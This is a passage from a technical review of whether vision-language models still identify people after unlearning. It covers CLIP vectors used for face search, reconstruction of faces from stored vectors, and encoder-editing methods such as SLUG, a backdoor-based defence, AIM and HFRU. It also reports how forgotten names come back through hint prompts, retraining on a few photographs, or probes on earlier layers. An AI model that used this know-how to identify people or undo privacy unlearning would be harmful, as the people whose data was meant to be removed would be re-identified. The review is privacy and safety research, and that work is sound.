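A service that returns image vectors needs no language backbone, so unlearning in a backbone can't affect it. Bhat and Jain describe a public example, the LAION-5B dataset, which came with CLIP ViT-L/14 vectors for its images, an index for finding similar vectors, and a web page for searching the dataset. They warn that such a search engine could become a face-recognition engine even if nobody intended it.

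Bhat and Jain also tested Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter photographs slightly to protect the people in them from face recognition. They searched again with altered versions of the 728 photographs for which the index had returned at least three acceptable matches. The index still returned at least one acceptable match for 84.07% of the photographs altered with Fawkes and 77.75% of those altered with LowKey. As in the original search, they used CLIP's own distances to decide which matches were acceptable.

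A stored vector can also reveal what someone looks like. Rubab and colleagues fed CLIP vectors of faces into image generators designed to take them. The pictures matched the originals on seven attributes, such as beards and glasses, 83% to 87% of the time, compared with about 60% for randomly transformed vectors. But the pictures rarely showed the same recognisable face. A face recogniser measured an average similarity of about 0.5 between two real photographs of the same person, but only 0.10 to 0.17 between a generated picture and its original. *From Measurement to Mitigation* tested four other reconstruction methods. Between 67% and 100% of the faces reconstructed from a dedicated face recogniser's vectors passed as the right person, but at most a few percent of those from CLIP vectors did. So someone who obtains a CLIP vector without the photograph can probably learn roughly what the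 person looks like, but not recover the face well enough for a recogniser to match it.

Open weights give the least protection, and LLaVA-1.5 is the clearest example. Cai and colleagues note that its vision encoder is OpenAI's 336-pixel CLIP ViT-L/14. Anyone can download that encoder and its matching text encoder. LLaVA's copy is unchanged, so downloading LLaVA adds nothing to what CLIP offers for identifying faces.

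No change to LLaVA can therefore withdraw the original CLIP encoder from use. Even if a developer erased a person from LLaVA's copy, the original would still match that person's photographs as well as before. Encoder unlearning could still make the new LLaVA less likely to name the person when people use it unmodified. It can limit access to the knowledge itself only if the developer trained its own encoder and never released it.

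### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have trained a probe on a multimodal model's vision encoder both before and after language-only unlearning. The claim that the encoder remains equally useful for identifying people is therefore based on the argument above rather than a measurement.

A measurement would still be useful to check that the encoder stayed the same. In experiments by Huo and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, updates that should have changed only the encoder lowered accuracy on text questions, which don't use it. A similar mistake could cause a language-only method to change the encoder, and comparing the encoder's vectors before and after unlearning would reveal the change.

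Most existing tests of unlearned multimodal models don't check whether the encoder can still be used to identify people. The relearning test by Ko and colleagues measures whether forgotten facts return to the model's answers. *AIM* changes the encoder, but its analysis of how the model groups questions about identity uses the last layer of the language backbone.

The closest evidence comes from a CLIP-style model without a language backbone. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) used an unlearning method that targets the links between images and captions. Afterwards, a linear probe on the image encoder's features still classified pictures from the forgotten classes with high accuracy. The paper attributes this to the method breaking those links without reorganising the image features.

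Ordinary image classifiers behave similarly. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), accuracy on forgotten classes fell to nearly zero within the first few training steps, while the accuracy of a probe on the network's internal features barely changed. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested four unlearning methods on small pictures of objects and animals in ten classes. The classifier then recognised the forgotten class at most 0.02% of the time, but a probe recovered it 70% to 83% of the time. The probe had scored 98.2% on the original network, so these methods damaged the features, but much less than they reduced the classifier's accuracy. Keeping the encoder frozen avoids even this damage.

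Language-only unlearning may also leave knowledge in the backbone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained small decoders to produce answers from the hidden layers of text-only models that had been trained to forget them. It found that current methods mostly stop the model's final stage from responding to the knowledge, which remains in the vectors of earlier layers. Someone with open weights might therefore be able to match a face with the encoder and recover linked facts from the backbone.

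### How much does this add to existing face search?

Anyone who wants to match a photograph to others would do better with a dedicated face recogniser. Several are free, and even the open-source library in Bhat and Jain's comparison outperformed CLIP.

The difference is much larger when false matches have to be rare. *From Measurement to Mitigation* trained a linear verifier on each network's frozen vectors and tested it on 80 other people. The target false match rate was 0.01%, which is at the lenient end of the range the paper gives for real systems. The table gives the percentage of true pairs that passed. Each range covers training with 1, 4 or 16 photographs per person.

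| Network | CelebA | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16.4–19.8 | 3.5–14.1 |
| DINOv2 | 4.5–5.7 | 1.5–5.0 |
| ArcFace | 93.7–94.0 | 70.7–80.1 |
| AdaFace | 93.6–94.2 | 31.5–66.1 |

These figures are rough. The CelebA test compares only about 6,400 pairs of different people, so a single false match gives a rate of 0.016%, above the target. The verifier also uses a penalty on large weights, the kind that made naming less accurate in Rubab and colleagues' experiments, so its results may understate what CLIP's vectors contain. The paper also comes from Persona, an identity-verification company whose customers would benefit if regulators considered such vectors harmless. Still, CLIP also performed far worse than the dedicated recognisers in Sony and colleagues' results.

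What matters for the added risk is how often CLIP succeeds when existing tools fail. Let $C$ mean that CLIP identifies the person and $D$ that a dedicated recogniser does. The increase in the chance of identification is

$$P(C \cup D) - P(D) = P(C \cap \bar{D})$$

Suppose a recogniser matches 94 of 100 photographs and CLIP matches 20. CLIP can add at most six matches, and it adds none if its 20 are all among the 94. The gain may be larger for difficult photographs, since adding the scores of BLIP-2's vision encoder improved AdaFace's results on Sony and colleagues' hard benchmark.

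An unchanged encoder gives most people little extra help in identifying a stranger from a photograph. It helps more when they have no labelled photographs, because CLIP can match the photograph against a list of names. But the people it can name are mostly famous, and their names are usually easy to find in other ways.

The added risk is greatest when someone has the vectors but not the photographs. A dedicated recogniser needs a photograph, whereas a stored CLIP vector can be compared with the vector for a new portrait even if the original picture is gone. *From Measurement to Mitigation* gives a reason organisations might hold many such vectors. Banks, marketplaces and social networks want to detect duplicate or manipulated images, but many can't use face recognition because of privacy law or their own policies, so they look for encoders that aren't explicitly biometric. A company could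 then hold a searchable collection of faces without having bought a face-recognition system. How often anyone misuses such collections is unknown.

### A general skill or knowledge of a person?

Another objection is that matching photographs of a person doesn't require stored knowledge about them. An encoder can match photographs of people it never trained on, as dedicated face recognisers routinely do. If a probe can still identify someone after unlearning, the encoder may just be good at describing faces.

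Researchers could separate the two by training a second encoder on the same data without any pictures of the person. If $a$ is a probe's accuracy with the original encoder and $a_0$ its accuracy with the second one, the part that depends on that person's pictures is

$$K = a - a_0$$

In the invented example, the probe correctly named the politician in 87% of the photographs. If it scored 85% with an encoder that had never trained on those politicians, $K$ would be only two percentage points, and nearly all of the probe's accuracy would come from a general skill. The same problem affects the experiments on image classifiers. A probe might still recognise cats using a network that never trained on them, because the network learned useful features from dogs and horses.

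The objection is therefore reasonable for matching photographs, though nobody seems to have measured $K$ for CLIP with a large group of people. It fails when CLIP supplies names through its text encoder, because Hintersdorf and colleagues' controlled experiment showed that CLIP's link between a face and a name depends on captioned photographs of that person.

The distinction also affects what counts as successful unlearning. Cai and colleagues' standard is a model retrained without the person's data, which might still match the person's photographs very well. To meet it, a developer would have to erase the name association but could leave face discrimination alone. A stranger with one labelled photograph of the person could then still identify them. To prevent that, the developer would have to make the encoder worse at distinguishing faces in general.

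### Are weights or vectors personal data?

Both the encoder's weights and the vectors it computes from photographs could count as personal data. European regulators have addressed the weights of AI models in general, but not those of vision encoders specifically.

At Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous. It concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that they can't always be considered anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case (EDPB, 2024). According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, one factor is how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model, including by singling out or linking individuals.

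Hamburg's regulator had earlier held that large language models don't store personal data, so people's rights over their data don't apply to the model itself, according to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP reads the EDPB's opinion as contradicting this view, counts 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and expects national regulators to reach different conclusions.

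Under the EDPB's approach, CLIP would be harder to treat as anonymous if there were evidence that an outsider could tell from its answers whether someone's captioned photographs were in its training data. Evidence that CLIP can match two photographs of a stranger would be less relevant, because this ability may not depend on the stranger's data. But the opinion doesn't settle whether any of this involves biometric data. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out that the EDPB left out special-category data, which is more strictly protected and includes biometric data used to identify people.

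A Spanish case gives some guidance on vectors. It concerned an app that lets people prove their identity or age by comparing a face scan with an identity document. datenschutz notizen's *Biometric data* explains that the app then creates and stores a template, a mathematical representation of the user's facial features. An industry group quoted in Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator’s biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme* says the Spanish regulator treated this template as special-category data. The group fears that the EDPB could extend the same approach to the rest of Europe.

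A CLIP vector of a portrait can help identify someone, but it describes the whole picture, and an organisation may compute it only to find similar images. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts biometric data when an organisation processes it to identify a person uniquely. The same vector could therefore fall outside the restriction in an image-search tool and inside it once someone uses it to match faces. In Britain, the data protection regulator's *Biometric data guidance* considers separately whether a recognition system uses personal information, biometric data and special-category biometric data. The regulator, the ICO, put this guidance under review after a new data law came into force in June 2025.

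Illinois's law on biometric identifiers covers scans of face geometry. Bhat and Jain argue that the law's definition is broad enough to include CLIP vectors, because the vectors can be used to recognize faces. But they are not lawyers and cite no court ruling, and a company could reply that CLIP encodes a whole picture and never measures a face.

A finding that an encoder contains personal data could have serious consequences for whoever trained it. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* says that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, European regulators might impose measures including fines, erasing some or all of the dataset, and retraining the model. Sun and colleagues interpret the right to erasure to mean that nobody should be able to recover the person from what remains. A developer who retrained LLaVA-1.5 with a new encoder still couldn't achieve that, because OpenAI trained the original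 encoder and anyone may already have a copy.

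## Can identity knowledge be removed from the encoder, and at what cost?

Language-only unlearning leaves the encoder's output unchanged, so a developer who wants the encoder to stop identifying someone has to edit the encoder. Several research groups have done this, and most of their edited models name the targeted people far less often. The groups tested for names and linked facts, but none tested whether the edited encoder can still match two photographs of the same person, so the evidence on its ability to tell faces apart is indirect.

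### One gradient and one layer

Cai and colleagues call their method SLUG, short for Single Layer Unlearning Gradient. To make CLIP forget a celebrity, they collect 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures of that person from LAION-400M as the forget set, and about 7,900 other captioned pictures as the retain set. The loss on the forget set is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - \cos(v_i, t_i)\big)$$

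where $v_i$ is the vector for picture $i$ and $t_i$ the vector for its caption. The loss rises as pictures move away from their captions, so unlearning means increasing it. SLUG computes the gradient of this loss once, at the original weights, along with the gradient of CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss on the retain set. It then gives each layer $l$ two scores:

$$\text{importance}(l) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_l L_{\text{forget}} \rVert}{\lVert \theta_l \rVert}, \qquad \text{alignment}(l) = \cos\!\big(\nabla_l L_{\text{forget}},\, \nabla_l L_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

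A layer with high importance has a large effect on the forget set relative to the size of its weights. Low alignment means that a step along the forget gradient should have little effect on the retain set. Suppose layer A has importance 0.5 and alignment 0.6, layer B has 0.4 and 0.1, and layer C has 0.3 and 0.3. SLUG rules out C because B is better on both scores. A and B both remain candidates because A has higher importance and B has lower alignment.

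SLUG moves the weights of the chosen layer in a straight line:

$$\theta_l^{*} = \theta_l + \lambda\, \nabla_l L_{\text{forget}}$$

(The paper prints a minus sign here, but with this loss a minus sign would pull the pictures closer to their captions.) If the step size $\lambda$ is too small, CLIP can still name the person, and if it is too large, CLIP loses other abilities. SLUG finds a value in between with ten steps of binary search, checking each candidate on a small validation set.

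The table shows the percentage of pictures that CLIP labelled correctly after forgetting one celebrity, averaged over five celebrities. The updates in the table all follow the forget gradient but change different layers.

| Layers updated | Forgotten person | ImageNet objects | 100 celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.05 | 60.12 | 61.38 |
| One, chosen by both scores (SLUG) | 0.00 | 59.96 | 58.32 |
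| One, chosen by importance only | 0.00 | 21.04 | 42.00 |
| One, chosen at random | 0.00 | 33.38 | 52.90 |
| All | 0.00 | 59.70 | 53.74 |

Changing even a randomly chosen layer was enough to stop CLIP from naming the person. The choice of layer mainly determined how much other knowledge CLIP lost, so SLUG's success is weak evidence of where CLIP stored the link between face and name. Hase and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about facts in a language model.

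Cai and colleagues then edited the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, separately for each of ten celebrities, and asked the model to name the person in 100 pictures of each. On average, the share of correct answers fell from 99.5% to 2.8%. The paper calls this measure "forget accuracy", and its printed formula gives the share of pictures misidentified. But the paper treats lower values as more successful forgetting, so the figures must be the share named correctly.

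The edits also made LLaVA worse at describing pictures in general. Its average score on the perception half of MME, a broad benchmark of visual questions, fell from 1,481 to 1,296. The drop varied widely by person, with 68 points for forgetting Tom Cruise and 303 for Lady Gaga. Accuracy on GQA, which asks about the contents of scenes, fell by only about one percentage point on average.

These ten people are among the easiest for LLaVA to recognise. Cohen and colleagues found that the same model could name only 3% of the celebrities in their dataset. Cai and colleagues also don't report how often the edited LLaVA could still name other celebrities, apart from a few example pictures.

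An edit designed to separate CLIP's image vectors from its caption vectors stopped LLaVA from naming people, even though LLaVA has no text encoder. Perhaps LLaVA's projector carries CLIP's link between face and name to the backbone, so breaking the link in CLIP also breaks it in LLaVA. But the projector and backbone learned to work with particular image vectors, and any large enough shift in those vectors might stop them from producing the name. The results for random layers in CLIP make this second explanation hard to rule out.

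### Does the face go with the name?

SLUG's forget loss compares pictures only with captions, so an edit can increase it without making two pictures of the same person harder to match. Suppose an encoder outputs three numbers, and the vector for the name "Ana" is $(1, 0, 0)$. Two portraits of Ana and one of Ben have the vectors

$$a_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0), \qquad a_2 = (0.6,\ 0.64,\ 0.48), \qquad b = (0,\ -0.6,\ 0.8)$$

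Ana's two portraits each have a similarity of 0.6 with her name, and their similarity with each other is 0.87. An edit now sets the first coordinate of each portrait's vector to zero. After rescaling to length one, the vectors become $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$. Their similarity with her name is zero, so CLIP can no longer name her. But their similarity with each other is still 0.80, and neither has a similarity above zero with Ben's portrait, so anyone with one labelled portrait of Ana could still recognise her in the other.

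A real edit changes a whole layer and could damage face discrimination much more than this, or very little. SLUG's effect on naming other celebrities was fairly small (3 percentage points in CLIP), which suggests it leaves most faces distinguishable. We don't know whether the forgotten person's face is one of them.

### Replacing a face with the average face

An older method specifies what the encoder should output for the person's pictures. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) adapts the backdoor attack, which plants hidden behaviour in a network. The network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. Here the trigger is the face of the person to be forgotten. When it appears, the image encoder should output a neutral vector $\Delta$, the average over many people's faces.

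The researchers train a copy $\tilde{M}$ of the original encoder $M$ by minimising

$$L = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \cos\!\big(M(x), \tilde{M}(x)\big) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \cos\!\big(\Delta, \tilde{M}(z)\big) \;+\; \beta\, \lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta \rVert$$

where $T$ contains ordinary pictures and $Z$ contains pictures with the person's face pasted into them at random positions. The first term keeps the copy's output on ordinary pictures close to the original's. The second moves the person's pictures towards $\Delta$, and the third discourages large changes to the weights. About 30 photographs of a person are enough, and training takes minutes.

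They tested the edited encoders with their own identity inference attack, on people the attack had detected before the edit. This is a demanding test of forgetting, because a person counts as detected if even one caption template succeeds. After they removed one or two people from CLIP ViT-B/32's image encoder, the attack no longer detected any of them. After they removed 64, it still detected 11.6% of them, and it detected about half when the encoder was an older convolutional one.

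The researchers also edited the text encoder so that it mapped a person's name to a word such as "human". This was easier, and the attack failed for all 64 names. But the edit wouldn't affect LLaVA, which doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. It would also do little to stop someone who has a copy of the original text encoder, because the image encoder's vectors haven't changed. Editing both encoders defeated the attack for every number of people tested, though that protection also depends on users using the edited pair.

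Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that faces are harder to remove than names because pictures of faces lie close together in CLIP's vector space. The average similarity between two face pictures was 0.48, compared with 0.30 between captions containing different names. Changing how CLIP represents one person's face therefore tends to change how it represents other people's too. After they removed 64 faces, CLIP's accuracy at naming people in the whole FaceScrub collection fell from 53.98% to 0.24%, and they suspect that the encoder had unlearned faces in general.

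This is the closest these experiments come to evidence about face discrimination, but it only tests naming. Naming would fail just as badly whether every face moved to roughly the same vector, leaving the encoder unable to tell people apart, or the faces moved away from their names but stayed distinct from one another.

The edit could even make one forgotten person easier to match. With a single person removed, that person's pictures had an average similarity of 0.93 with the target vector. Two pictures that each have this similarity with the target must have a similarity of at least

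$$\cos(2 \arccos 0.93) = 2 \times 0.93^2 - 1 \approx 0.73$$

with each other, which is well above the 0.48 for two arbitrary faces before the edit. If other people's vectors stayed roughly where they were, two photographs of the forgotten person would stand out as a match. Anyone who knew the target could also guess that this person had asked to be removed. When many people share the same target, they become hard to tell apart from one another, but the second problem remains.

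Erasing one person while sparing everyone else is difficult for a more general reason. An encoder that treats Ana's photographs differently must still distinguish her from other people somewhere in its layers. That distinction may not show in the final output, but someone with the weights could look for it by attaching a probe to an earlier layer.

### Learning a target, then matching it

*AIM*, published in August 2026, also edits only the encoder but chooses its target differently. Its first stage turns the perturbation from its pilot experiment into a single pattern $T$, added to every picture of the people to be forgotten. Training adjusts this pattern until the model refuses to answer identity questions. Penalties keep the pattern small and make it move all the pictures' vectors in a similar direction.

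In the second stage, training changes the encoder so that the original pictures produce the same vectors as the perturbed ones did:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|V_f|}\sum_{V \in V_f} \big\lVert E_\theta(V) - E_{\theta_0}(V + T) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $V_f$ is the set of pictures to forget, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the encoder's weights before and during the edit. Each update divides the gradient for a weight by that weight's estimated importance to everyone else:

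$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \left(F_{\text{all}} - F_{\text{forget}}\right)^{-1} \nabla L(\theta)$$

$F$ is a version of Fisher information that measures how much each weight affects the encoder's output. If two weights have the same gradient but one matters four times as much for encoding the people who should stay, that weight moves a quarter as far. The developer computes $F_{\text{all}}$ once, right after fine-tuning, and can later remove people from the encoder without keeping anyone else's photographs.

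*AIM* uses invented people, including those in ReMem, a benchmark with several pictures of each person. The table gives the percentage of questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered with the right keyword. The new pictures come with reworded questions. MMUnlearner, the weight-masking method of Huo and colleagues, needs data about the people the model should still know, while *AIM* doesn't.

| Share of people forgotten | Method | Forgotten, same pictures | Forgotten, new pictures | Retained |
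|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Before unlearning | 93.3 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| 5% | AIM | 30.0 | 45.2 | 76.7 |
| 5% | MMUnlearner | 23.3 | 23.8 | 96.1 |
| 10% | Before unlearning | 91.7 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| 10% | AIM | 38.3 | 35.1 | 78.8 |
| 10% | MMUnlearner | 0.0 | 3.6 | 22.1 |

AIM removed about half to two thirds of the correct answers about the people to be forgotten, and about a fifth of those about everyone else. When 5% of the people were to be forgotten, MMUnlearner removed more of the correct answers about the first group and fewer about the second, but at 10% it destroyed most of the model's knowledge of both groups. AIM had little effect on the older MLLMU-Bench, where multiple-choice accuracy on the people to be forgotten fell only from 39.2% to 35.2%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

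The edited model doesn't usually refuse, even though the first stage trained the pattern to produce refusals. In one example, it responded to a photograph of the invented shift supervisor Kenji Tanaka by saying that Akira Kimura works as a cafe server. It made the same kind of mistake with a retained person. A deletion request carried out this way could therefore lead the model to attach someone else's name and job to the photograph. The backbone also doesn't change, so it can still answer text questions that give the person's name.

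Newer models such as Qwen3-VL send features from several levels of the encoder to the backbone, so changing only the final output could let identity information through from the other levels. AIM therefore matches a separate target at each of these levels. When it was set to forget 5% of the people, Qwen3-VL-8B's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.6% on those people and from 69.0% to 66.4% on the retained people.

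### Three celebrities to forget, seven to keep

The strongest reported result for an encoder edit comes from *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which compared 13 methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each method had to make the model forget Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne but keep its knowledge of seven other public figures, including Arsène Wenger and Viktor Orbán. The dataset had 500 photographs of each person, a fifth of them reserved for testing.

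Like SLUG, RAZOR edits the encoder by choosing parts of the network that matter to the forget set and conflict little with the retain set, but it can edit several parts over several steps. HFRU, published in May 2026, first trains the encoder on photographs of the people to be forgotten, with wrong labels. It then uses reinforcement learning, with rewards for not recognising those people, for still recognising others, and for giving a sensible general description instead of an invented identity.

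Lin and colleagues asked each model to name the person in a photograph and, in a separate test, asked yes/no questions such as whether the person was Alex Ferguson. In the table, forgetting is the percentage of photographs of the forgotten people for which the model did not name or confirm the person correctly. Retention is the percentage of photographs of the other people for which it did. General ability is the average score on four benchmarks.

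| Method | Naming: forgetting | Naming: retention | Yes/no: forgetting | Yes/no: retention | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.67 | 81.14 | 2.00 | 99.14 | 59.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.14 | 46.60 |
| WGA | 39.67 | 93.43 | 76.67 | 97.71 | 59.40 |
| MMUnlearner | 100.00 | 86.86 | 59.00 | 99.29 | 60.67 |
| SLUG | 95.67 | 21.29 | 11.33 | 95.00 | 26.28 |
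| RAZOR | 94.00 | 40.29 | 7.00 | 95.00 | 58.83 |
| HFRU, first stage only | 99.67 | 90.57 | 91.00 | 74.00 | 60.50 |
| HFRU | 99.67 | 99.14 | 96.00 | 99.43 | 60.47 |

WGA is a variant of gradient ascent that concentrates on the words to which the model still assigns the highest probability. Like gradient ascent, it updates every weight in the model.

HFRU is clearly the best method in this test. Lin and colleagues attribute its yes/no result to its changing the visual representation directly, whereas other methods may only suppress words. But RAZOR also edits only the encoder, and its yes/no score for forgetting was lower than those of seven of the eight methods that updated every weight. The comparison therefore supports HFRU but doesn't show that encoder edits work better in general.

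As in Sun and colleagues' binding test, the right answer to these yes/no questions is always yes. RAZOR's model answered yes for 93% of the photographs of the forgotten people and 95% of those of the others, so it may have been answering yes to nearly every question. Its low score therefore doesn't prove that it could still recognise the three people.

After HFRU, the model answered no for nearly all of the forgotten people's photographs and yes for nearly all of the others', so a general bias toward either answer can't explain the result. The model also can't have learned to say no whenever a question mentions Alex Ferguson, because HFRU changes only the encoder, which never receives the question. The edited encoder must therefore produce different output for the three forgotten people than for the seven retained ones, even in new photographs. It may now give the three similar vectors, or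 it may give each of them a distinct new vector that the backbone can't match to a name. In the second case, a probe could still identify them.

The test is also small and favourable to HFRU. Lin and the four colleagues who ran it also developed HFRU, and they took their accuracy measures from the paper that introduced it. The retained people are those HFRU trains the model to keep recognising, which probably explains why its accuracy in naming them rose from 81.14% to 99.14%. Lin and colleagues don't report what happened to the many other celebrities the model could name. The retention scores wouldn't show whether HFRU had erased most of them, and the four general benchmarks probably wouldn't either.

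The experiment also doesn't compare encoder edits with backbone edits. The eight methods that Lin and colleagues group as full-parameter fine-tuning update the whole model, including the encoder, and none of the 13 methods updates only the language backbone. This version of SLUG may not be representative either. It reduced the model's general ability by more than half, a far larger loss than in Cai and colleagues' tests on LLaVA. Cai and colleagues designed SLUG for CLIP and removed one person at a time from LLaVA. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified some implementation details.

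### Bringing the names back

Lin and colleagues also tried to undo the forgetting. They first added a vague hint to the question, such as that the man is a veteran football coach. This helped several unlearned models, including those edited with SLUG and RAZOR, name the forgotten people again, but it did not change the forgetting scores of HFRU or MMUnlearner.

Retraining on photographs of the forgotten people, with the original model's answers as labels, restored the names much more effectively. For most methods that had suppressed the names without badly damaging the model, the model could soon name the people again. SLUG and RAZOR lost most of their effect after retraining on 1% of the photographs, probably about a dozen pictures. HFRU resisted better when the model had to produce a name, but on yes/no questions the same small amount of retraining raised the share of the forgotten people's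 photographs that got a yes from 4% to about 61%. MMUnlearner kept the names suppressed the longest. Retraining on unrelated pictures restored nothing and made the model worse at recognising the retained people.

It isn't clear that this retraining recovered old knowledge. The attacker retrained the model on the same three people used to test it, and a model that had never known them might also have learned them from a few photographs. Ko and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining on some forgotten people and testing on others. Lin and colleagues' result is better evidence that the edited models could still easily learn to tell these faces apart, which may be all an attacker with the weights and some labelled photographs needs.

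### How much ordinary vision is lost

Ko and colleagues found that the overlap between weights important to identity and weights important to ordinary vision is greatest in the encoder and projector, and they recommended editing the backbone instead. *AIM*, by the same five researchers, edits the encoder and reports a related problem. Without its safeguard, the gradients for forgotten and retained people's pictures pointed in partly opposite directions (an average cosine of about −0.12), and the conflict was strongest in the encoder's later layers. A step that moves the forgotten people's vectors towards their target then tends to push the retained people's vectors the other way.

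The measured cost of encoder edits nevertheless varies widely. The next table gives accuracy on general tests that don't ask who anyone is.

| Method and model | People removed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1 | MMBench | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| Backdoor defence, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1 | ImageNet-V2 | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| Backdoor defence, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64 | ImageNet-V2 | 52.5 | 47.7 |
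| AIM, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5% of benchmark | VQAv2 | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| AIM, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% of benchmark | VQAv2 | 67.6 | 60.9 |
| AIM, Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% of benchmark | VQAv2 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| HFRU, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3 | Average of four | 59.9 | 60.5 |

These scores come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But within the backdoor experiments, removing the first person lowered accuracy by about four points, and removing another 63 lowered it by less than one more. Most of that loss evidently comes from retraining the encoder at all, rather than from the number of faces removed. The damage may also be greater than the drop on ImageNet-V2. After Hintersdorf and colleagues removed 64 faces, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday objects and animals, fell from 68.73% to 43.99%.

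*AIM* tests Ko and colleagues' concern more fairly by checking whether the model can still describe the forgotten people's own portraits, with questions about visible features such as glasses and shirt colour. According to an automatic grader, 82.7% of LLaVA's answers kept their original meaning after AIM, compared with 33.3% after MMUnlearner. So an encoder edit can preserve most of a model's perception of a portrait, even though identity and perception depend on many of the same weights. However, AIM also left many of the identity answers on that benchmark intact, and a stronger edit might have damaged perception more.

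The overlap suggests that encoder edits need constraints, but it doesn't prove that they can't work. HFRU trains on the people the model should keep, and AIM limits how much it changes the weights that matter for those people. Both did well on general tests in at least one model. But preserving knowledge of seven people, or of a few hundred invented ones, is much easier than preserving it for everyone a web-trained encoder can recognise.

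### Keeping names and faces out of the training data

A developer training a new encoder can try to prevent it from learning identities by removing people's names from the captions or blurring faces in the pictures. The two measures affect different abilities.

The captions in Conceptual Captions 3M had names removed. In the controlled experiment from *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, models trained on this dataset rarely linked a celebrity's face with a name unless the researchers had added photographs captioned with that person's name. This is good evidence that a CLIP-style model needs captions with names in order to name people. However, the experiment doesn't measure how well name removal works as a safeguard, because the researchers chose celebrities who already seemed rare or absent in the dataset.

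A filter would also have to miss very few names. If someone appears in 200 captioned photographs and a filter removes their name from 95% of the captions, ten captions still name them. In the same experiment, ten photographs were usually enough for the attack to detect someone.

The simplest caption filter would remove every proper name, so the encoder would also lose the names of landmarks and brands. A filter for people's names only would have to classify "Washington" as a person or a place from a short caption. Even with a perfect filter, the encoder could still learn to tell faces apart, since networks can do this without names. The projector and backbone could then attach names to the faces if their own training data contain those names.

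Blurring faces in the training images is meant to keep the encoder from learning to tell faces apart, since it is never trained directly on the details that distinguish them. But if the captions still name people, the encoder can learn to associate a name with a hairstyle, a uniform or a familiar stage. It might also apply general visual skills to sharp faces in user uploads. Blurring faces in the uploads, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-4V, is a stronger safeguard.

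Blurring faces in the training data would probably hurt mainly the tasks that need faces, such as describing an expression or estimating someone's age. None of the four encoder-editing papers compares its edits with an encoder trained on blurred faces or name-free captions, so they can't show whether prevention reduces general ability more or less than removal does. Prevention also can't remove identity knowledge from encoders that are already public.
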